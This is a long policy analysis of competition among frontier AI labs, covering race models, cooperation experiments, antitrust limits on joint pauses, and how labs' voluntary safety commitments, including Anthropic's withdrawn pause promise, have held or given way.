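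Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also describe how an extra developer could make the race safer if it is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private competitors to be more cautious. A new developer's motives can therefore matter more than the fact that it adds one more competitor. Armstrong and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that every team has the same level of enmity.

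In practice, total resources are not fixed, because new labs often bring new money, as xAI did. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that each lab keeps its own computing power when others join. The analysis covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab wipes out all the labs.

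| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he set the value of a head start so that three labs would use half their computing power for research. The differences between the rows are more informative. A third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk, a fourth adds 6, and a fifth adds nothing because the others are already going as fast as the model allows.

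These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same no matter how many labs share it. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, each lab may slow down as more join. Even so, the total risk rose with every lab Gan added, up to five, because a disaster could start in more places.

More labs also make it harder to lead by example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of *N* labs makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. For two labs any prize is enough, but for three it must be more than 3 times that amount, and for seven more than 35 times. In this model, a small step like Anthropic's six-week delay would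 be more likely to slow a single rival than six. A drastic slowdown works only slightly better. When one of three labs drops to the speed of the common limit, the others reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

### Do the assumptions fit AI labs?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only one team wins, but so far the lead has changed hands quickly, and labs that lost first place have kept most of their customers. Gan's model allows for this by making the prize depend less on arriving early. If a head start is worth half as much, the chance of catastrophe among three labs falls from 75 to 49 per cent, slightly below the chance with two labs when a head start has its full value.

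The early market may be a poor guide to how the race ends. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that a lab with better private models can use them to build the next ones faster, so its lead could grow until nobody can catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some writers expect whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability to be able to take over the world. If labs believe there can be only one winner, they will race to be first even if that belief is wrong.

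Enmity in these models therefore includes more than dislike, since two labs on excellent terms would still have high enmity if the winner took the whole market. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this to analyse a proposal under which AI developers promise to donate a large part of any enormous future profits. If the winner must give away half, and every firm values a donated dollar at 60 per cent of a dollar of its own, enmity of 1 falls to 0.625 and expected safety among five teams rises from 0.17 to 0.27. Labs do not have to like or trust their rivals' leaders for this to work, but each must trust the winner to pay.

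The models also fix how much speed labs give up for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Some safety work slows labs much less than that or even makes up for the delay, since a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell. Reducing the slowdown from safety work would help, but Gan's results suggest that labs would use up part of the benefit by going faster. In his model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent.

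*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance their technology while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause if their technology is only slightly ahead of safety knowledge, and both race if it is far ahead, probably because each further step then adds less danger than the one before. Racing remains possible even when safety knowledge improves almost as fast as the firms can advance.

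Choi and colleagues add customers and courts, which are missing from the models of Armstrong and Han and their colleagues. In their model, two firms can each release an AI system now or test it first. If a system is unsafe, it causes harm, and the firm pays for part of that harm and can then withdraw the product. Competition may still cause firms to release too early, particularly when being first is valuable and the two systems are so similar that they are likely to be either both safe or both unsafe. But competition can also cause firms to release too late, because if testing reveals little, each may wait for the other to release its product and discover the danger.

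Liability law corrects only part of this problem. Choi and colleagues show that lawmakers could set liability so that the firms' best joint choice is also best for society, but each firm might still release early to beat the other. Whether a model can be withdrawn also matters. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

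According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), well-designed private liability can deter unsafe release even when the danger is existential. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so the company would have to pay beforehand, perhaps through compulsory insurance priced according to the risk.

Even with these additions, a close race for a large prize still makes labs less careful. But the number of labs then seems less important than the value of being first, which liability, profit-sharing or an ordinary competitive market could each reduce.

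### Would fewer labs concentrate power?

If fewer developers are safer, a single developer should be safest, since it has no rivals to race, but whoever controlled it could become too powerful for anyone else to restrain. A company or government whose AI did most of the economy's work would depend much less on workers, taxpayers or soldiers, who have historically limited what rulers can do. Competition policy exists partly to prevent such concentrations of power, so it conflicts with the advice to reduce the number of labs.

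The race model can be used to roughly compare the risks of a race with those of a monopoly. Suppose a good outcome requires that the AI is safe and that nobody uses it to seize power. With enmity of 1, five teams achieve safety only 17 per cent of the time. Even if those teams would never abuse their power, a single developer with complete safety would be the better choice unless its chance of abuse exceeded 83 per cent. With enmity of 0.1, five teams are safe 78 per cent of the time, so on the same assumption the single developer is the worse choice if its chance of abuse exceeds 22 per cent. People who disagree about merging labs may therefore agree about the danger of monopoly and differ only on how dangerous the race is.

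Both calculations favor the single developer by assuming that it would be completely safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a monopolist keeps advancing until the extra profit no longer justifies the risk to its own business, and it ignores harm to everyone else. The managers of a sole project could also misjudge the risk, and they would have no competitor's results to check their judgment against.

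The assumption of a single winner also weakens the objection about power, because it is inconsistent to fear a winner-takes-all race and rely on the losers to keep the winner in check. If the first lab to succeed takes everything, one will dominate even if five compete, though the winner is harder to predict. If several labs can share the market indefinitely, having more of them does spread power, but then labs have less to lose by falling behind and the race is less dangerous.

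Some proposals try to get the safety of a single developer without giving one country or company control. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that a multinational consortium develop the most advanced AI, with member states sharing control and banning such development everywhere else. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a more limited idea, an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

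A national project would be easier to set up than an international one but would solve less. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Merging the American labs would end the race among them but might intensify the one with China. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a contest could end with the United States overtaken, with a war, or with both countries losing control of the AI. They also think China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, so an American project might start that race. An international project would avoid this only if China joined, and it would need so much power over every other developer that it would itself be a serious concentration of power.

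Sharing knowledge could slow a race without reducing the number of labs. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes its discoveries about capability, none can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Power would also stay dispersed. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, so a lab could still get a head start. Publishing would also give dangerous abilities to people outside the labs, a risk that Gan's model leaves out.

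In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI voluntarily promised to end a late-stage race by dropping out. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a promise helps most when the lab that makes it is second and the third is far behind. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and enmity is 1. If the second team withdraws, the leader's margin grows from 0.05 to 0.1, and its safety rises from 5 to only 10 per cent. If the second team also gives the leader enough staff and computers to reach a capability of 1.1, safety rises to 30 per cent. The help increases safety more than the withdrawal does,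 and a similar promise from the third team would add to both effects.

The Charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values, how close that rival was to building AGI, and what helping would involve. Those judgements would be hardest to make about Google and Anthropic, the most likely candidates, because distrust of Google led to OpenAI's founding, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic's.

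## Why is an agreement harder among many developers than among few?

Any member of a safety agreement can break it, whereas only OpenAI could break its Charter, which was a promise by one company. Any developer outside a safety agreement can also take advantage of it. Both problems get worse with more developers, though how much worse depends on the agreement.

### Patience, defection and checking

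Economists usually use a price agreement to explain why agreements are harder to keep among more participants. Suppose *n* firms sell the same product and agree to keep its price high, which earns them a total profit of 1 in each round, or 1/*n* each. A firm that slightly undercuts the others wins every customer and earns the whole 1, but from the next round on the others match its price and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ be the present value to a firm of a unit of profit in the next round. Keeping to the agreement forever is then worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 1, so the agreement holds only if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This minimum is 0.5 for two firms and 0.83 for six, because cheating earns a firm the same amount in either case but a firm in the larger group loses a smaller share of future profit.

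δ depends on how likely the market is to survive, as well as on patience. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the market will disappear before the next round, δ cannot exceed 0.8, which is enough for five firms but not for six. A lab that expects the next model or two to decide the race is in a similar position. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. If the other firms need two rounds to notice cheating, the minimum δ rises to 0.71 for two firms and 0.91 for six.

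AI labs are probably less tempted to break an agreement than the firms in the price game, because a lab that breaks a speed limit by a few weeks doesn't immediately take all its rivals' customers.

A larger group is also more likely to include a defector, as in the earlier example of seven rivals. If each lab independently has a 10 per cent chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection is 27 per cent for three labs and 57 per cent for eight. But an agreement among eight labs that can survive one defection is safer than an agreement among three that cannot, because the chance that two or more of the eight defect is only 19 per cent. In reality the labs' decisions are not independent, since one lab's defection gives the others a reason to follow.

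It also becomes harder for labs to inspect each other as more labs join, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of labs. Three labs form 3 pairs, while six form 15. A shared inspector would need only one relationship with each lab.

| Developers | Minimum δ for cooperation | Chance that at least one breaks ranks | Pairs that must check each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 19% | 1 |
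| 3 | 0.67 | 27% | 3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 47% | 15 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 57% | 28 |
| 13 | 0.92 | 75% | 78 |

*The Tragedy of Productivity* describes another effect of group size, which it traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. If the gain from defecting and the total harm it causes are fixed, and each of *N* players bears about 1/*N* of the harm, players in larger groups have more reason to defect. This fits overfishing well, since a boat in a large fleet bears little of the damage it does, but it fits human extinction badly, since the head of a lab would die whether the lab had two rivals or twenty.

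### What happens in experiments

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) tested the effect of the number of firms in a market in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*. Participants played firms in markets of two, three, four or five, and in each of 25 rounds they chose how much to produce. They faced the same rivals throughout and could not talk to them. Everyone in a market would have earned more if all had produced less, but each could gain by producing extra.

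Some pairs held production down. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced almost as much as firms would under perfect competition. Unspoken cooperation therefore disappeared well before groups reached seven, the number of labs near the frontier in late 2026.

Labs can talk to each other, however, and talking helps a lot. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had groups of two, four, six or eight set prices, with and without a chance to communicate. Communication raised profits at every group size, with the largest gains in medium-sized groups, and groups that had talked kept colluding after they could no longer do so.

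A price agreement gives each firm a reason to cheat even if it trusts the others. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment without that temptation. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

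In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of players were choosing 1. Most pairs who kept the same partner settled on 7. The payoffs help to explain the difference. As in the assurance game, a player who expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1 should choose 7 only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. With 14 others, the player must be about 95 per cent confident that each one will choose 7.

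The experiment matches AI development best if a disaster at any one lab would ruin them all, because everyone's safety then depends on the least careful lab. It is weaker evidence about the difference between three labs and seven, because the large groups had at least 14 members and the players couldn't talk or inspect each other's choices beforehand.

### Holdouts and small treaties

Countries that negotiate environmental treaties have a similar problem, because a country that stays out still benefits when others pollute less. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that when countries can freely join and leave a treaty, only a few stay in if cooperation would bring large gains. Many stay in only when the treaty achieves little more than they would have achieved without it.

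A simple model of this kind with seven labs shows why. Suppose each unit of restraint by one lab is worth 1 to every lab, including itself, and that *q* units cost the lab *q*²/2. A lab acting alone chooses 1 unit, because restraint beyond that would add more to its costs than to its own benefits. In an agreement with *k* members, each member also counts the benefit to the others, so each chooses *k* units.

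| Labs in the agreement | Total restraint by all seven | Worth to a member | Worth to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | – | 6.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 19 | 11 | 18.5 |
| 6 | 37 | 19 | 36.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 24.5 | – |

The seven labs do best collectively if they all join, but that agreement would not last. If one lab left, its payoff would rise from 24.5 to 36.5, because the other six would still restrain themselves a lot. Labs keep leaving until three remain. A member then gains nothing by leaving, since its payoff would be 8.5 either way, and a fourth lab would lose by joining, since its payoff would fall from 12.5 to 11. Total restraint is then 13, compared with 49 if all seven had stayed.

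The model probably understates the harm from holdouts in AI because it leaves out competition for customers. A country that refuses to cut its emissions mostly benefits from cleaner air, whereas a lab that refuses to slow down can also take business from the labs that did. But a holdout has less to gain if rushing could cause a disaster that would destroy it too.

### When two firms slow down by themselves

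Fear of such a disaster can restrain rivals even without a government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, models when this fear would restrain two profit-seeking firms. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, so it continues during a pause until safety knowledge catches up.

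The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. The model expresses this as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, rising risk does. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Two cutoffs then matter, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. In one example α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

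- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, two firms that are level will not keep to a safe pace. The danger is too small to justify the lost growth.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm keeps pace if it expects the other to do the same, and races if it expects a race.
- Above 1, pacing is stable but a permanent race is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

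Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, as long as the firms recognise it. Faster safety progress and more patience also help.

When pacing works, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader. The leader may race a little further before it pauses to wait. Once the two firms are level and safety knowledge has caught up, both advance at the speed of safety progress. The follower has no reason to slow down earlier, because the leader would then have to wait longer and lose more by waiting. If safety knowledge is too far behind at the start, the leader never pauses.

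A leader thus has to give up its lead, which is worthwhile only if the rival then keeps the agreement. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are stable. A leader that slows down for a rival that never stops racing ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to make a profit-seeking firm refuse to slow down.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm can hide a new model for six months before releasing it, while safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. In the middle range of danger, pacing can hold if this delay is short but may break down if it is long. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting progress on unreleased models.

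The model has only two firms, so it cannot show how much harder pacing would be with seven. A leader might have to wait for several followers, each a different distance behind, and any of them could restart the race. Even with two firms, fear of disaster leads to pacing only if each firm expects the other to respond to that fear.

### Four teams around a table

People have tried out agreements of this kind in a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), written by the organisers, describes what usually happened in 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Players typically formed four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and research projects, some of them in secret, and then learned what the others had done.

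Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. The organiser could then privately ask each team whether it would comply or cheat, and cheating was easier if the players had put little work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Cooperation mostly came from governments that took over companies or formed partnerships with them.

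The companies often told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the organiser offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay over safety concerns, and no team ever took it.

These results are suggestive at best. They rest on the recollections of three organisers who helped design the game and wrote reports on only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules also gave each team its own victory conditions, which encouraged competition. But many of the players worked on AI or were training to do so, and conference sessions drew people with a strong interest in AI risk. Such players might be more likely than most to cooperate, yet agreements among only four teams still broke down.

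### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

The experiments suggest that larger groups need to talk to cooperate, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Regulators also rely on the theory about group size when they oppose mergers, since fewer firms can collude more easily. Having many firms in a market therefore helps protect customers from price-fixing, but it also makes it harder for labs to cooperate on safety.

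Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

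A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. A lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and it could owe three times the damage if it lost.

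The legal risk also depends on how labs design a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and other labs would pause work on similar models. According to Felstead, this raises little legal concern if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, but a great deal if the labs sign a joint commitment. Separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though they could still have much the same effect. But the notifications, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

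In his 2025 paper on collaboration between labs, Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. One such law, the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and, if the venture has notified the government, limits plaintiffs to their actual losses, but Congress did not design it for companies that want to stop research together.

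In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank, urged them to include safe harbours, or clear descriptions of lawful cooperation, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Felstead prefers a law requiring labs to stop when their models cross set thresholds, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals, but he considers this solution the least likely to come soon.

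Amodei wrote in September 2026 that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said his company saw no need for one. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the three companies had already been working together for several weeks. Lehane argued that companies in other industries, such as airlines, have often helped each other with safety.

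Airlines are a good precedent for AI labs sharing safety information, but not for agreeing to slow down. Airlines exchange safety data, but in 2015 the Justice Department investigated the largest American carriers on suspicion of jointly limiting the number of seats. Lehane and Amodei may have disagreed less than it seemed, if Lehane was thinking of shared safety work and Amodei of the pace of development.

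Lehane's confidence was tested early, on 18 September, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes the possible harm to paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treats Amodei's essay as the offer, and cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They still have to prove that the executives made an agreement, since companies may lawfully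 express the same opinion.

Some senators wanted to give AI companies more protection from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on the attempt in mid-September. Claims Journal describes a bill by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The bill would reduce the legal risk of sharing information, which is the easiest kind of safety agreement, but not necessarily the risk of agreeing to limit the speed of AI development.

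Many officials and critics suspected a commercial motive. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration likened the companies' request for an exemption to digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

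Specialists mostly think the labs can do without an antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

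Several of the Chamber's experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure labs about federal prosecutors, but it would not bind state attorneys general or stop consumers from suing. It would also give less reassurance the more an agreement restricts development.

### Do all the labs have to join?

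An agreement can start with a few leaders. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect rivals that trained models on their outputs. This shows that three leaders can work together without waiting for everyone else, but it is weak evidence that they would also cooperate against their own interests, because they had an obvious commercial interest in sharing this information.

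A small group can also grow. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) used a game in which the lowest effort again decided the result. Groups that began with 12 players failed to coordinate. Some groups that began with two players and grew slowly kept their effort high, provided newcomers had seen how the group had behaved. Labs could copy this by starting with two or three members, publishing their record of compliance and then admitting others. This takes time, though, and a core of three that paused would have only about three months before Moonshot caught up.

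A government can inspect labs that don't trust each other, so that six labs need 6 inspection relationships instead of one for each of the 15 pairs. It can also fine labs that cheat and, unlike a voluntary agreement, compel domestic holdouts to take part. The simulation games offer some support for this approach, since cooperation there usually came from governments. But an American regulator has no direct authority over a lab in China. A private standards body, such as the one labs planned in 2026, could do the inspecting but would have less power over labs that refused to join.

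Labs can also make their promises conditional. Felstead quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If seven labs each made a binding promise to pause once the other six had made the same promise, none would risk pausing alone, and none could gain by refusing, because a refusal would cancel the pause for everyone. Such promises work only if the conditions match. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Labs with different triggers might wait for each other indefinitely. The consumers' lawsuit also shows that public conditional promises can carry a legal risk, since plaintiffs may portray them as offers to collude.

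Treaties often use a threshold for the same purpose. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after at least 11 parties that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of them had ratified it. If an agreement in the model with seven labs took effect only when all seven joined, a lab that stayed out would get 6.5 instead of 36.5, so it would do better to join and get 24.5.

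But the threat has to be believable. If one lab refused, the other six would each get 19 by going ahead without it and only 6.5 by giving up. A holdout that expected them to go ahead would stay out. Thresholds also give bargaining power to any party whose participation is essential. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could not take effect until countries responsible for 55 per cent of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused, that threshold could not be met without Russia, which ratified the protocol in 2004 after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. An agreement that required all seven labs would give each of them the same power.

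In addition to setting a threshold, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. A safety agreement could do something similar by denying holdouts advanced chips or cloud computing. If the labs and their suppliers arranged this themselves, they would risk another antitrust case, this time for a group boycott, so a government would probably have to impose the restriction.

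## Which agreements between labs have held, and which have given way?

AI labs have been making safety commitments to governments, the public and each other since 2023. Most of these are easy to keep, so it is often hard to tell whether a commitment held or was never tested.

### Commitments to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect the models' weights (their trained parameters) from theft, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House never set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

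Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13.

All 16 companies had made the same promises, and nobody was enforcing them, so comparing how well they kept each one gives a rough idea of how much the burden of a promise matters when the number of parties stays the same. Every company publicly described its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. But the average score for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Serious protection against theft is expensive and gets in researchers' way.

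The scores may understate a company's security, because Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what they could read, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Low cost didn't guarantee compliance. Paying outsiders to report flaws costs a large company very little, yet half of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment.

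The wording also left gaps. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a new model that matched the leading one. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a much bolder promise. They included xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Four more joined later, bringing the total to 20 developers on three continents. Each was to publish a safety framework by February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. On paper, each also agreed to a conditional pause, meaning it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

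Most of the signatories published a safety framework, which was the easier half of their promise. GovAI counted 12 companies with one in early 2026, so at least eight signatories had none. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

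A company can almost always avoid breaking its promise to stop, because it sets its own thresholds and can raise them before a model reaches them.

The European Union finished its Code of Practice in July 2025. Following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. More than 25 companies signed the code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the rest harmful to innovation and objected to the copyright rules in particular.

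Neither company cited possible cheating by rivals as a reason for refusing. xAI's refusal is especially hard to attribute to competition, because the company accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and turned down the others.

Staying out of the code also gains a company less than staying out of a voluntary scheme. Meta, which stayed out, still has to obey the Act, under which the European Commission is due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework only documents compliance, and a few months of enforcement is too short a time to show whether the code will make any lab do something expensive.

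### Promises with a way out

Some labs' own safety frameworks let them do less if a rival does less. OpenAI announced such a clause in April 2025 in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a post about its rules for handling the most serious risks. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

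Google DeepMind's framework, which the company had revised two months earlier, is vaguer. Whether Google adopts the safeguards the framework lists may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

When METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, it suggested an exception for a careful developer whose rivals rushed ahead. The developer could continue its work, but only after trying everything else, and it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that the work was no longer safe. Karnofsky (2026) reproduces the exception in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

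OpenAI can use its clause only if it concludes that weaker safeguards would add no meaningful risk, and a company that wants to keep up with its rivals has a strong incentive to conclude that.

Such clauses are more likely to apply when there are more labs. If each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a risky system without good safeguards in a given year, a lab with six rivals has a 47 per cent chance of being free to relax its own rules. If it relaxes them, the others may have grounds to do the same.

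### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its rules required the company to have specific safeguards ready if a model reached a given level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind.

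Even this promise had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much looser second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. GovAI notes that the exception was in a footnote.

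The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. To meet its third level of safeguards, the company built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy very much like this one. The work required busy people across the company to help, and the policy gave them a shared reason to do so. Within a few months of the policy's first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks.

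But when the third level came due in May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard. According to the company's record of changes, the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level did not call for it.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

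- The tests had not given clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other labs and governments to act, and an ambiguous result persuaded nobody.
- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in federal politics.
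- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

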